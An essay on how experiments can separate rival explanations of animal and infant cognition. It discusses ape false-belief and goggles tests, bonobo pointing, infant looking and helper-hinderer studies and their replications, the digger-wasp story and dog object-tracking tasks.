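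This is useful evidence, but fewer looks also make an effect harder to detect, and the apes may have found the lifeless version dull and attended to it differently. Even if the control excludes Heyes's explanation, the apes could still be using the rule about where people search, because that rule doesn't apply to a scene without people.

### A barrier that looks the same either way

In 1998 Heyes suggested another kind of experiment, now known as the *goggles test*. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles of different colours. It can see through one pair but not the other, although nobody could tell which from the outside. The animal then meets somebody wearing one of the pairs. If it treats wearers of the two pairs differently, it must be using its own experience, since it has never watched anybody else in these goggles.

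Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), combined this idea with the stone film. They used white cloth screens on wheeled frames instead of goggles. One screen was opaque, and the other was made of layers of mesh that an ape could see through from close up. The two looked the same from a distance. For about five minutes, an experimenter showed each ape objects beside and then behind one of the screens. The next day, after a short reminder, all the apes watched the same film. The man saw King Kong put the stone in a box, then went behind a screen instead of leaving the room. King Kong moved the stone to the other box and then took it away.

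An ape that knew the screen as opaque should take the man to have missed everything and expect him to search the first box. An ape that had seen through the screen should take him to know that both boxes were empty, and so have no particular expectation. The team used two measures, the first look and a score based on looking time:

$$\text{score}=\frac{T-D}{T+D}$$

Here T is how long an ape looked at the box where the man last saw the stone, and D is how long it looked at the other box. An ape that looked at the first box for three seconds and the second for one would score 0.5, and equal times would give 0.

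Of the 47 apes, 30 looked at a box while the man was reaching. The two groups did not differ in their first looks (p = 0.46), but they did differ in their scores (p = 0.033). The 13 apes that had found the screen opaque favoured the first box (p = 0.019), while the 17 that had seen through it had no clear preference (p = 0.42). Both groups had attended equally to the stone's movements, so it is unlikely that the screen simply distracted one group more.

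The statistical evidence is modest. A researcher with two measures has two chances to find an effect, and the simplest correction for this would double the p-value of 0.033 to 0.066. Kano and colleagues reply that looking time has given more consistent results than first looks in similar studies. They also point out that the results from the apes with the opaque screen matched those from the second version of the 2016 test, which other researchers have had particular trouble repeating with people. But the same team ran both studies, and most of these apes had been in the 2016 one, so a repetition by a new team with new apes would provide better evidence.

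If we accept the result, it excludes any rule that uses only what appears in the film, because both groups saw the same film. But a sceptic can propose a rule that also uses the apes' own experience. Perhaps they learned whether the screen blocks a line of sight, and expected the man to search in the last place to which he had a clear line of sight. Kano and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Andrews had already raised a similar worry about goggles. An animal that has worn the opaque pair may have learned only that one can't do things while wearing them, and conclude that the wearer will be easy to steal from. In his lecture notes *Nonhuman Mindreading*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill likewise suggests that an animal may apply what it has learned about objects to others without thinking about their minds.

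Other goggles tests have had mixed results. In 2007 Penn and Povinelli reported that chimpanzees did not beg more from a person in a see-through visor than from one in an opaque visor. In 2015 Katja Karg and colleagues found that chimpanzees were no more likely to follow the gaze of a person in a see-through mask than in an opaque one. In another of Karg's experiments, chimpanzees could steal food from two boxes, but a person would take the food away if she saw them coming. She could see through one box's lid but not the other's, though the lids looked the same from the chimpanzee's side. The chimpanzees tended to reach for the food behind the opaque lid. Competing for food may have motivated them more than following someone's gaze, or they may not apply what they know about seeing to every situation.

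### Helping and pointing

Where an ape looks is hard to interpret, so researchers have also tested whether apes act on what others believe. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017), David Buttelmann and colleagues had a person try to open a box that he wrongly believed held his object. The apes chose the other box, where the object was, more often than chance, as if they understood that he wanted the object. They responded differently when he knew where the object was and so presumably wanted something else from the box he was trying to open. When he had no idea where the object was, their choices were at chance. This pattern is hard to explain by a rule that people who missed something make mistakes. A rule that people look for their things where they last saw them explains it more easily, but the apes would also need some idea of what the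 person wants.

Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested whether apes inform others. Three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, each watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups. A human partner sat opposite, and the bonobo got the food if the partner found it. While the experimenter hid the food, a barrier stood between the partner and the cups. The barrier was opaque in half of the test trials and had a window in the other half. The partner then waited ten seconds, looking over the cups and wondering aloud where the food was.

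Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind. They pointed more often, and sooner, when the partner had not seen the food being hidden. The odds of a bonobo pointing for a knowledgeable partner were about 0.29 times the odds for an ignorant one (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.67). In a further test, Nyota pointed more for an ignorant partner than for an empty seat, so he was not just reaching for the food. The primatologist Catherine Crockford, who was not involved in the study, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three bonobos showed the effect. She called the work valuable but wanted to see it repeated with more animals.

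This experiment concerned ignorance, which is easier to represent than a false belief, and critics doubt it shows that apes can represent even ignorance. In *Informing does not require attributing ignorance* (2025), Amanda Royka and Laurie Santos distinguish thinking that someone doesn't know from having no idea whether they know. A prisoner who sees a stranger pass the window would point at the key outside without first deciding what the stranger knows. Similarly, a bonobo might recognise that a partner who saw the food being hidden will take the right cup, and otherwise point just in case. Royka and Santos suggest testing whether apes make specific predictions about ignorant people. An ape that understands ignorance might be surprised if a person who hadn't seen where the food was hidden found it on the first try among 50 places. In *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye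 agree that their experiment alone can't rule out this interpretation, but they think their own fits the wider evidence on apes better.

In *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, Tauzin (2025) proposes that rewards explain the bonobos' behaviour. On this account, the bonobos learned during practice that they didn't need to point, because the partner always saw the food being hidden and always found it. The window trials were much like practice, but with the opaque barrier, a bonobo that didn't point got the food only about a third of the time. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos learned during the test, which counts against part of this explanation. But the bonobos could have known for years that pointing gets food from people, and held back only when the scene resembled practice. A test with two barriers that looked alike from the bonobo's seat,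 as in the goggles tests, would help to separate the explanations.

Tauzin and colleagues had earlier tested many more apes on a new task. The apes adjusted how they pointed, but not to give an ignorant partner better information. Townrow and Krupenye reply that their own task was clearly cooperative, whereas in most pointing experiments the person already knows where the food is, so an ape only needs to point clearly.

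### Experiments designed to exclude every rival

The philosopher Robert Lurz agrees that earlier tests, including the goggles test, don't solve the logical problem, but he thinks a better one could. A behaviour-reader can tell from another animal's line of gaze which objects that animal is facing, but not whether an object looks different to it from how it really is. Lurz therefore designed an experiment about illusions. Buckner examines it in detail in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* (2014).

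A subordinate chimpanzee first learns that a dominant one takes real, yellow bananas and ignores fake, orange ones. Then, alone, it learns from toys and other objects that a red transparent sheet makes yellow things look orange. In the test, the dominant faces a real banana through a red sheet and a fake one through a clear sheet. A mindreading subordinate should go for the real banana, because it will look fake to the dominant. According to Lurz, a behaviour-reader should avoid the real banana, because the dominant has a direct line of gaze to a yellow banana.

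Buckner replies that a behaviour-reader can use more than line of gaze. From the subordinate's side, a yellow object behind the red sheet at first seems to offer the same opportunities as an orange object in the open, so the subordinate might learn to group the two situations. After seeing the dominant ignore orange bananas in the open, it could expect the dominant to ignore a yellow one behind the red sheet, without thinking about how things look to anyone.

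Lurz and Carla Krachun proposed another experiment, in which a competitor chooses between grapes behind glass that changes their apparent size. Butterfill objects that things have appearances whether or not anyone is looking. An animal can learn that camouflage makes insects hard to find without thinking about what the searcher experiences.

Sober tried to separate the two chains by a correlation instead. In experiments by Alicia Melis and colleagues in 2006, chimpanzees stealing food from a human competitor preferred an opaque tunnel to a transparent one, and a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. Sober suggests giving each animal both choices close together in time. Let O mean that it picks the opaque tunnel and Q that it picks the quiet door. With the situation held fixed, the predictions are

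$$\text{mindreading: } P(Q\mid O)>P(Q)\qquad\text{behaviour-reading: } P(Q\mid O)=P(Q)$$

A mindreader can connect the two choices by thinking that the competitor might notice, whereas a behaviour-reader with separate rules about tunnels and noise has nothing to connect them. Andrews objects that a behaviour-reader might have the idea of being detected, which covers both sight and sound but needn't involve a mind, since litmus paper detects acid without having one. The correlation could also have an ordinary confound, because a chimpanzee might be more careful on some days than others and choose better at both tasks on those days.

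### Evidence from many tasks together

If no single experiment can exclude every behavioural rule, a group of experiments might exclude more of them. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, bases this argument on John Stuart Mill's *method of agreement*. If many different situations lead to the same effect and have only one thing in common, that thing is probably the cause. Chimpanzees treat a person or another chimpanzee as unable to see something when that individual's back is turned, its eyes are closed, or a barrier is in the way. Halina argues that the other individual can't see in any of these situations, but that they share no single observable cue.

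The history of the research supports her claim that such evidence can change minds. In 1996 Povinelli and Timothy Eddy found that young chimpanzees hardly distinguished between people who could and couldn't see them, and most researchers accepted that chimpanzees didn't understand seeing. But those chimpanzees had to choose which of two people to beg from, which took hundreds of training trials to teach. In 2004 Juliane Kaminski and colleagues tested chimpanzees with one person at a time, and the chimpanzees were more sensitive to whether that person could see. Other teams got similar results, and by 2008 most researchers had changed their view.

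Lurz thinks that "direct line of gaze" covers many of these cases. It explains the results with barriers and turned backs, and a sceptic can extend it to closed eyes by adding that the eyes must be open. It can't explain why chimpanzees prefer a quiet trapdoor, though Andrews's idea of detection is one way to do so. But as the behaviour-reader's concept grows to include everything that lets others find out about things, it becomes harder to distinguish from the concept of noticing. Andrews concludes that knowing about behaviour in this organised way can simply be knowing about minds.

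Buckner also thinks the dispute is partly about what counts as representing a mental state. We recognise cows by their look, their mooing and the smell of manure, and a well-disguised horse could fool us. Our concept can still be of cows rather than of these signs, partly because we would learn to use better evidence of cows if we came across it. Similarly, Buckner proposes that an ape represents seeing if it can learn new signs of whether others see, and use them together with old ones in several new situations. By this standard, Karg's chimpanzees give mixed evidence, since they used what they had learned from their own experience when competing for food but not when following someone's gaze.

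Combining results from many different tasks gives much stronger evidence that apes understand what others see than that they understand what others believe. The evidence that apes understand false beliefs comes from fewer studies, mostly by overlapping teams, and the main ones all involve an object that someone moves or removes. Mill's method needs situations that differ in many ways, but in all of these main studies an ape could make the same predictions without understanding beliefs, by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

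### Logic or ordinary underdetermination?

Halina thinks the sceptics' argument proves too much. Suppose an ape knows that a certain situation leads others to see food, and that seeing food leads them to take it. It can then infer that the situation leads them to take the food. So any successful mindreader also knows enough to make the same prediction without thinking about minds. The philosopher Carl Hempel described the same difficulty for science in general. If a theory about electrons connects one observation with another, we can always state the connection without mentioning electrons, but physicists don't stop believing in electrons because of this.

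If sceptics use "behaviour-reading" to mean whatever rule would match a mindreader's predictions, Halina's argument implies that no experiment can refute their hypothesis, but also that it predicts nothing new and would also apply to people. Andrews adds that even speech wouldn't settle the question, since a behaviour-reader could learn to talk about beliefs from living among speakers. Experiments can test particular behaviour-reading rules, though, and Krupenye and colleagues tested the rules about where the stone was first and last. Both failed.

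So the problem is ordinary underdetermination, except when sceptics allow themselves to change the rule after every result. A rule that somebody adjusts afterwards will fit perfectly, but we also need to ask how likely a behaviour-reading ape was to have that rule in the first place. Take some invented numbers for the goggles test. Suppose a mindreading group of apes would produce the observed difference with probability 0.7. Suppose there is one chance in four that behaviour-reading apes would use what they learned about the screen to work out the man's line of sight, in which case they would do equally well. Otherwise they would produce the difference only by luck, with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is

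$$\frac{0.7}{0.25\times0.7+0.75\times0.05}\approx 3.3$$

The result then favours mindreading, but only moderately. Someone who thinks apes are almost certain to reason about lines of sight would get a ratio close to 1, but should support that belief with evidence from outside the experiment. It is therefore reasonable to ask researchers to exclude the most plausible alternatives, but a mistake to demand that they exclude every alternative before counting any evidence for mindreading.

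Apes could plausibly have an ability that lies between reading behaviour and understanding belief. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill suggest that people have a simple system, present from infancy, that records where someone last encountered an object, and a slower, more flexible one that represents beliefs. Apes might have only the simple system, which would be enough for every test described here in which an object moves. But it should fail when someone is mistaken about *which* object something is. Suppose a toy is red on one side and blue on the other. A man sees the red side as the toy goes into the left-hand box, then sees the blue side as it comes out and goes into the right-hand box. He thinks there are two toys, so he should look for the red one on the left. An ape that tracks only where he last encountered the toy should expect him to look on the right. Kano and colleagues say that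 researchers still need to run tests of this kind to find out whether apes represent beliefs or only something similar.

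## What do infants' looks and reaches show about what they understand?

Krupenye and colleagues adapted their films for apes from a test for two-year-olds. Children eventually understand beliefs and talk about them, so the dispute about children is over when this understanding begins. A baby can't answer questions or follow instructions, so psychologists rely mostly on where it looks and what it reaches for.

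### Three measures and what they assume

One method times how long infants look at an event. Researchers set up an expectation, show one outcome that fits it and another that doesn't, and infer surprise if infants look longer at the second. *Infant expectations of instant or delayed gratification* planned to have infants watch someone who could eat a marshmallow now or wait. In one condition, a speaker promised her a second marshmallow for waiting, and the researchers predicted that infants would look longer if she ate at once. In the other, the speaker only listed the two choices, and they predicted longer looking if she waited. A general liking for watching people eat could not produce both patterns. But the second prediction assumes that infants expect people to eat food in front of them. If infants have no such expectation, equal looking in that condition would not show whether they had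 understood the promise in the other.

A second method, *anticipatory looking*, records where infants look just before somebody acts. Researchers assume that an infant who predicts an action will look where it is about to happen. Very young infants may not do this even when they remember what they have seen. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months*, 18-month-olds looked towards an object's hiding place before the object reappeared. Nine-month-olds showed no systematic pattern, probably because their anticipatory looking was still immature.

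In the third method, researchers offer an infant two objects or puppets and record which one it touches first. They assume that the infant reaches for the one it likes better, and that it likes this one because of what the puppet did earlier rather than its colour, position or something pleasant that happened nearby.

### Objects out of sight

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget used reaching to study *object permanence*, the understanding that things continue to exist when nobody can see them. In the 1930s he described hiding toys from his own children. Babies younger than about eight months did not try to lift a cloth he had placed over a toy they wanted. Slightly older babies would find a toy under one cloth, watch him hide it under a second, and then search under the first again. Piaget concluded that young infants don't believe that a hidden object still exists.

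A baby who doesn't search for a toy hidden under a cloth may remember the toy but be unable to plan the two steps of moving the cloth and then grasping the toy. If so, Piaget under-attributed understanding to babies, because he mistook a limit on performance for a lack of competence.

In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tried to avoid the problem with a test that required no search. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box in the screen's path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, the screen hid the box but swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box were not there. The infants looked longer at the impossible event.

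The experimenters had designed the test to account for the possibility that infants simply look longer at whatever is new to them. The infants had already seen the full swing many times, so a preference for new movements should have made them look longer at the possible event, in which the screen stopped early. But when infants have not finished taking something in, they often prefer to see it again. In 2000 Richard Bogartz, Jeanne Shinskey and Thomas Schilling repeated the test with infants who had first watched different versions of the event. They found that looking times depended on how each test event compared with what an infant had already seen, not on whether the event was possible. Infants who had watched fewer practice trials were more likely to prefer the familiar movement.

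The drawbridge result is therefore weak evidence on its own, but experiments without screens also suggest that young infants know a hidden object still exists. In 1986 Bruce Hood and Peter Willatts showed five-month-olds an object and then turned out the light. The infants reached more often towards the side where the object had been, which is hard to explain if it had ceased to exist for them. Yet difficulty with planning can't be the whole reason babies fail to search. Yuko Munakata and colleagues taught seven-month-olds to pull a towel to bring a toy within reach. The infants did this better when the toy was behind a transparent screen than when it was behind an opaque one, although the action was the same. Perhaps a young infant's memory of a hidden object is strong enough to affect where the infant looks or reaches in the dark, but too weak to support a sequence of actions. If so, Piaget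 underestimated infants, but by less than some readings of the drawbridge test imply.

### Looking ahead to a mistaken search

Children don't usually pass spoken tests of false belief until about age four. But in 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds already understand false beliefs, based on a test that measured how long the infants looked. Two years later, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra tested two-year-olds by recording where they looked in anticipation. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues describe the design in detail in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021).

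The children watched films of a woman behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. In two practice trials, a bear puppet put a ball in one of the boxes while she watched. The windows lit up, a sound played, and 2.75 seconds after these signals began she reached through the window above the ball. In the test, the puppet moved the ball from the left box to the right, then took it away while the woman's back was turned. One group saw her watch the move before she turned round, so they should have expected her to reach to the right. The other group saw the puppet move the ball only after she had turned, so they should have expected her to reach to the left. Because the ball was gone, neither group could succeed by looking at where it really was.

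Southgate and colleagues tested 36 children and analysed 20. Most of the excluded children had not looked at the correct window in the second practice trial. The team reasoned that a child who doesn't predict the woman's action in an easy case can't be expected to do so in a hard one. Of the 20, most looked first at the window that matched the woman's false belief. The rule that people search where they last saw something could also explain these looks, as it could with apes. Later teams also had trouble replicating the result.

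Kampis and colleagues, who included Southgate and Csibra, showed the original films to 160 children in Copenhagen and Budapest. They used a bell instead of a ringing phone to make the woman turn away, because children in 2019 might not recognise the old ringtone. Parents wore opaque glasses or kept their eyes shut so they could not unwittingly guide their child. The team excluded 70 children, mostly for inattention. The remaining 90 had all looked at one side or the other in the second practice trial, 49 of them at the correct side. In the test, 22 of those 49 looked at the correct side, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

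The practice trial explains why this result reveals so little about what two-year-olds understand. Suppose that some children really predicted the woman's action and the rest looked left or right at random. If *n* of the 90 were predicting, the expected number of correct looks in practice is

$$n+\frac{90-n}{2}=49,\qquad\text{so } n=8$$

By this rough estimate, 8 of the 49 children who passed had predicted the action and 41 had been lucky. Even if all 8 understood false beliefs perfectly, we would expect only 28 or 29 correct looks in the test, against 24 or 25 if nobody understood them. A study of 49 children can't reliably detect that difference, and the true value of *n* may well have been zero. Kampis and colleagues therefore call the null result "uninterpretable" as evidence about competence. They also conclude that nobody should keep citing the 2007 result as evidence that two-year-olds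 understand false belief. In the 2007 study, 20 of 31 children had passed the practice trial, but 31 coin tosses would produce at least 20 heads about 7% of the time, so many of those 20 children may have been lucky too.

A better test would use films that do make toddlers look ahead and start with something easier than false belief. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) did both. The large team included Baillargeon, a leading defender of early understanding. In pilot studies, toddlers looked ahead to where an agent would go to reach its goal. The main study compared an agent that knew where its target was with one that did not. The 703 adults distinguished the two cases, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference.

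This failure is more informative than the one in Copenhagen and Budapest, because toddlers had already predicted actions in films of this kind. But Lucie Zimmer, whose dissertation covers the same study, reports that the toddlers looked towards the target's location when the agent knew where it was, and even more strongly when the agent was ignorant. Toddlers who understood ignorance should have had no preference in the second case, and toddlers with no idea of knowledge or ignorance should have looked there about equally in both. Neither pattern appeared, so something else in the films probably affected the toddlers. Zimmer suggests that it was a difference in timing or the difficulty of the task.

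Zimmer also thinks this is likely because infants seem sensitive to what others know in other kinds of test. Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012) asked whether 18-month-olds would step in before an adult made a mistake. The adult's toy was no longer in either of its two possible hiding places, and each now held something unpleasant. Infants tended to warn her about the place where she wrongly believed the toy was, but warned her about both places equally if she had no idea where it was. The looking tests were meant to detect this same distinction between false belief and ignorance, though an infant could again succeed by expecting her to search where she last saw the toy. Kampis and colleagues note that some other wordless tests of false belief have also failed to replicate, so a single success of this kind is limited evidence.

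### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published the best-known experiment that measures infants' reaching. They showed 6- and 10-month-olds a "climber", a wooden disc with large plastic eyes, trying and failing to get up a hill. In some scenes a helper pushed it to the top, and in others a hinderer pushed it down. Afterwards, most infants reached for the helper rather than the hinderer. They also chose the helper over a neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer. When the experimenters replaced the climber with a block that had no eyes and did not move by itself, the infants had no preference, so they had not simply liked upward movement. Hamlin and colleagues concluded that infants judge others by how they treat third parties, and suggested that this ability is unlearned.

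Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the climber bounced up and down after reaching the top, but not after the hinderer pushed it down. Infants might have liked the bouncing and reached for whichever character they had seen with it. Elizabeth Spelke had challenged sceptics about infant cognition to test their simpler explanations, and held that "No hypothesis should be considered guilty until proven innocent". To meet that challenge, the team made the climber bounce at the bottom, after the hinderer's push, instead of at the top. Most of the 10-month-olds then chose the hinderer.

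Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the infants tested by Scarf and colleagues may not have realised that the climber wanted to reach the top, because its pupils were loose and often pointed downhill. In the 2007 videos, the pupils pointed uphill. Hamlin showed one group of infants the 2007 videos and another group those by Scarf and colleagues. Two other groups saw new videos that separated the direction of the climber's gaze from the bouncing.

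| Source of the scene | Eyes fixed uphill | When the climber bounced | Infants who chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf and colleagues | No | After help | 12 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | No | After hindering | 4 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | No | After both | 8 of 16 |
| Hamlin, using the 2007 videos | Yes | After help | 20 of 24 |
| Hamlin, using Scarf and colleagues' videos | No | After help | 9 of 24 |
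| Hamlin, new videos | Yes | Never | 19 of 25 |
| Hamlin, new videos | No | After help | 12 of 25 |

In Hamlin's results, infants preferred the helper only when the climber looked uphill, whether or not it bounced. This counts heavily against bouncing as the full explanation. However, an infant might enjoy seeing something move where it is looking, and come to like the character that was present when this happened, without thinking about what the climber wanted. The samples are also small enough that a real difference can easily disappear or a chance one can look convincing. Scarf and colleagues found that 12 of 16 infants chose the helper when the climber bounced after help, but Hamlin found that only 9 of 24 did with Scarf and colleagues' own videos of that scene.

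Other laboratories struggled to reproduce the preference. In the original study of one version, in which a puppet tries to open a box, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) failed twice to replicate this result in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) took detailed advice from Hamlin on how to run the study, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

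Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, including Hamlin, ran the hill experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents for *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. The helper was the choice of 49.34% of infants who saw the climber, and 55.85% of those who saw the characters push an inanimate object chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%.

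We can infer from the percentages that about 300 infants saw the climber. With that many, it is unlikely that much more than 55% of infants would choose the helper under these conditions, so the study is strong evidence against a preference as large as the one reported in 2007. It is weaker evidence that infants can't tell helping from hindering, because that conclusion assumes that an infant who saw the difference would reach for the helper in this set-up. An infant might miss what the climber wants, or might see it but be more interested in one character's colour. Lucca and colleagues leave open whether the preference is weaker than people had thought, doesn't exist, or develops later. The result from Schlingloff and colleagues makes later development less plausible, because their infants were 14 to 16 months old.

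Defenders of early social evaluation could blame the films whenever a study fails, unless they predict which films will work. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) did this in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*. They chose a story in which a puppet drops a ball and another puppet either returns it or takes it away, because an analysis of earlier studies had found a larger effect with this story than with the box story. They registered their predictions beforehand and tested 11-month-olds over video calls. The infants looked more at the puppet that always helped. When one act in five broke the pattern, the preference became unreliable or disappeared. Woo and colleagues also cite analyses that pool many studies, including the failures, and still find a robust preference. Pooled estimates can be too high, though, if researchers were less likely to publish small studies that found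 nothing.

Woo and colleagues measured looking rather than reaching, and longer looking is ambiguous. In an earlier study that Scarf and colleagues discuss, three-month-olds looked at the helper for about 13 seconds and the hinderer for about 6, and the experimenters took this as a preference for the helper. In the drawbridge test, longer looking is supposed to mean surprise. Infants could also stare at a puppet because they are wary of it, so researchers need an independent reason to think that longer looking means liking in a particular test.

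Even a reliable preference for a helper would not show what infants think about it. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) discusses an experiment in which infants regained interest when a character switched from helping someone to hindering them. The infants may have thought the character was nice, thought it cared about this particular individual, or only noticed a different kind of event. Tests with a new recipient can help distinguish the first two explanations, because infants who think the character is nice should expect it to help strangers too.

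### What children can tell us later

Most infants learn to talk within a few years, but even then they can't report what they thought when they watched the climber, because people remember almost nothing from their first two or three years. When a four-year-old explains where someone with a false belief will search, she shows only what she understands at four.

People who can talk are more useful for checking the measures. We know that adults can tell knowledge from ignorance, so the result from the 703 adults shows that anticipatory looking can detect this understanding. It can also miss understanding. Kampis and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and Leslie in which adults looked at the expected place if the object had left the scene, but not if it was in the other box, although they could surely have said where the person would search. In *Adults, but not preschoolers or toddlers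 integrate situational constraints*, children watched an agent take the same path to a goal several times before something blocked it. Two- and five-year-olds still looked ahead along the blocked path. Five-year-olds presumably know that nobody can get past a complete barrier, so they probably looked there because the agent had gone that way before.

Researchers can also test the same children as infants and again when they can speak. Zimmer cites evidence that infants who are better at predicting what others are trying to do later tend to do better on tests of understanding minds. This suggests some continuity, but an attentive infant may also just become an attentive four-year-old who does well on many tests. Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues found that children's anticipatory looks followed false beliefs at four, about the age when children begin to pass the spoken test, but not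 at two or three.

Looks and answers can differ even after speech begins. Zimmer tested children at 27 and 36 months, when they have started to use words like "know" but usually can't yet explain how knowing differs from thinking. At first they looked more at a character who was said to know where an object was than at one who was said only to think so. When a narrator asked them a few seconds later where the object was, they looked more at the second character. They may have been reconsidering, or they may have looked away from the first character because they had already looked at it for a while.

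Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2023) propose that children come to understand beliefs in two steps. Infants and toddlers first learn to respond appropriately to a misinformed person while interacting with them. At preschool age, children learn to compare perspectives and to judge, as onlookers, that somebody's belief is false. If this is right, the spoken test measures only the later ability, and a child's answer at three or four doesn't show whether they had the practical understanding at 18 months.

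## Which test designs best separate rival explanations?

Researchers who study animals need experiments in which rival explanations predict different behaviour, because they can never follow up with a spoken test, as they can a few years after a toddler takes a looking test. Pfungst created such an experiment by removing a cue. Researchers can also change the situation partway through, replace the materials, look for a particular mistake, compare several tasks or write the explanations as computer models.

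### Moving the wasp's prey

A female digger wasp paralyses a cricket and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls it in. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported that when he moved the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was inside, she dragged it back to the entrance and went in again without it. He did this forty times with one wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

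Moving the wasp's cricket back to where it was at an earlier step separates two explanations that fit undisturbed behaviour equally well. If the wasp remembers having just checked the burrow, it has no need to check again. If each step merely triggers the next, the wasp should repeat the sequence from that earlier step.

The story became famous as proof of the second explanation. The engineer Dean Wooldridge retold it in 1963 without mentioning Fabre, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used it for thirty years. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", from the wasp's genus *Sphex*, for mindless behaviour that only looks intelligent. *Animals and Rational Agency* presents it, along with the story of Clever Hans, as a true tale about the pitfalls of interpreting animals.

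*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the tale to its origins and finds that it leaves out contrary evidence. Fabre had also tried another colony, where after a few trials the wasps dragged their crickets straight in. Wooldridge's probable source, a 1931 book co-written by H. G. Wells, also mentions the American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham. Their wasp repeated the visit at most seven times before she gave it up. In 1985 Jane Brockmann published a more systematic test, in which she moved the prey of 31 wasps to 15 different positions. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in, five gave up searching, and four did not finish for other reasons.

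A wasp that keeps repeating its visit to the burrow may have a use for it. Walter Teschner found in 1959 that some wasps turn round inside so they can come out head first and grab the prey. To skip the visit, they would have to learn another way of turning. Brockmann thought re-entering the nest was probably an adaptation to prey getting stuck in it. The design therefore misleads when the experimenter misjudges what the repeated step is for.

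It also tests only one step, and a wasp that is inflexible at that step may be flexible at others. In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) offered paralysed caterpillars to a species that returns to feed its larvae. Just before inspecting their nests, 22 of 25 wasps refused the caterpillar, but just after, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took it. This rules out a reflex to drag in any caterpillar lying at the entrance. Oi and colleagues conclude that the decision depends on what the wasp learns inside. But the results would be the same if wasps followed a fixed routine and accepted caterpillars after any inspection, whatever they found.

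Separating those two explanations requires changing what the wasp finds. The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends did this around 1940 with plaster nests, which let him add or remove caterpillars. Mothers adjusted how much food they brought according to what they had found on their inspection visit, and the effect could last into the next day. In a more recent field study described by the University of Exeter, Jeremy Field and colleagues swapped caterpillars while mothers were preparing their burrows. Mothers given larger caterpillars waited longer before bringing more food. According to the University of Cambridge, this delay lets them start new offspring earlier. These mothers kept track of up to nine nests, and only 1.5% of 1,293 deliveries went to another female's nest. Field adds that nobody yet knows how they do it. The wasps' schedule does not show that they think back to what they have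 already done, as a person would.

Changing the situation can also count against a richer explanation. Some crows and parrots can pull up food hanging from a string on their first attempt. This may be sudden insight, or the birds may keep pulling because the sight of the food coming closer rewards each pull. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* (Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues, 2016) describes two experiments that disrupted this reward for New Caledonian crows. One restricted the birds' view of the food, and the other used looped strings so that the first pulls did not move the food. The crows did much worse in both.

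### When the task hides the ability

A change to the test can also add a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. Dogs easily find food after watching someone put it in a container. To find out whether they can still follow it when the container moves, experimenters hid food in one of two identical containers at opposite ends of a beam, then turned the beam. After a half-turn, the dogs did worse than chance. Further conditions cast doubt on the explanation this result suggested, that the dogs could not keep track of food they couldn't see.

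| What happened after the food went in | Correct choices (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Beam turned 180° | 34% |
| Beam turned 90° | 82% |
| Beam turned 90° behind a screen | 53% |
| Dog walked 90° round a still beam | 82% |
| Dog walked 180° round a still beam | 81% |

After a half-turn the scene looks the same as before, except that an empty container now stands where the full one was. The dogs' memory of the old place probably competed with what they had just watched. A quarter-turn leaves no container in the old place, and a dog that walks round the beam sees the scene from a new angle. The dogs probably did not find the food by smell or by reading the experimenter's behaviour, since both cues would have worked just as well in the condition with the screen.

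An older version of the task had the opposite flaw. An experimenter carried an object behind a screen in a small container and brought the container out empty, and dogs searched behind the correct screen. Later experiments suggested that the dogs were using the positions of the container and the experimenter.

It is still unclear what the successful dogs understood. They may have pictured the food inside the container, or just linked that container with food and followed it with their eyes. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* takes the first view and credits dogs with understanding that a hidden object moves with its container. *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events* (2023) calls the matter controversial, but cites experiments of another kind. In one, dogs sniffed more than usual after they saw one type of food go into a container and another type come out. Following the container by eye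 does not easily explain the extra sniffing.

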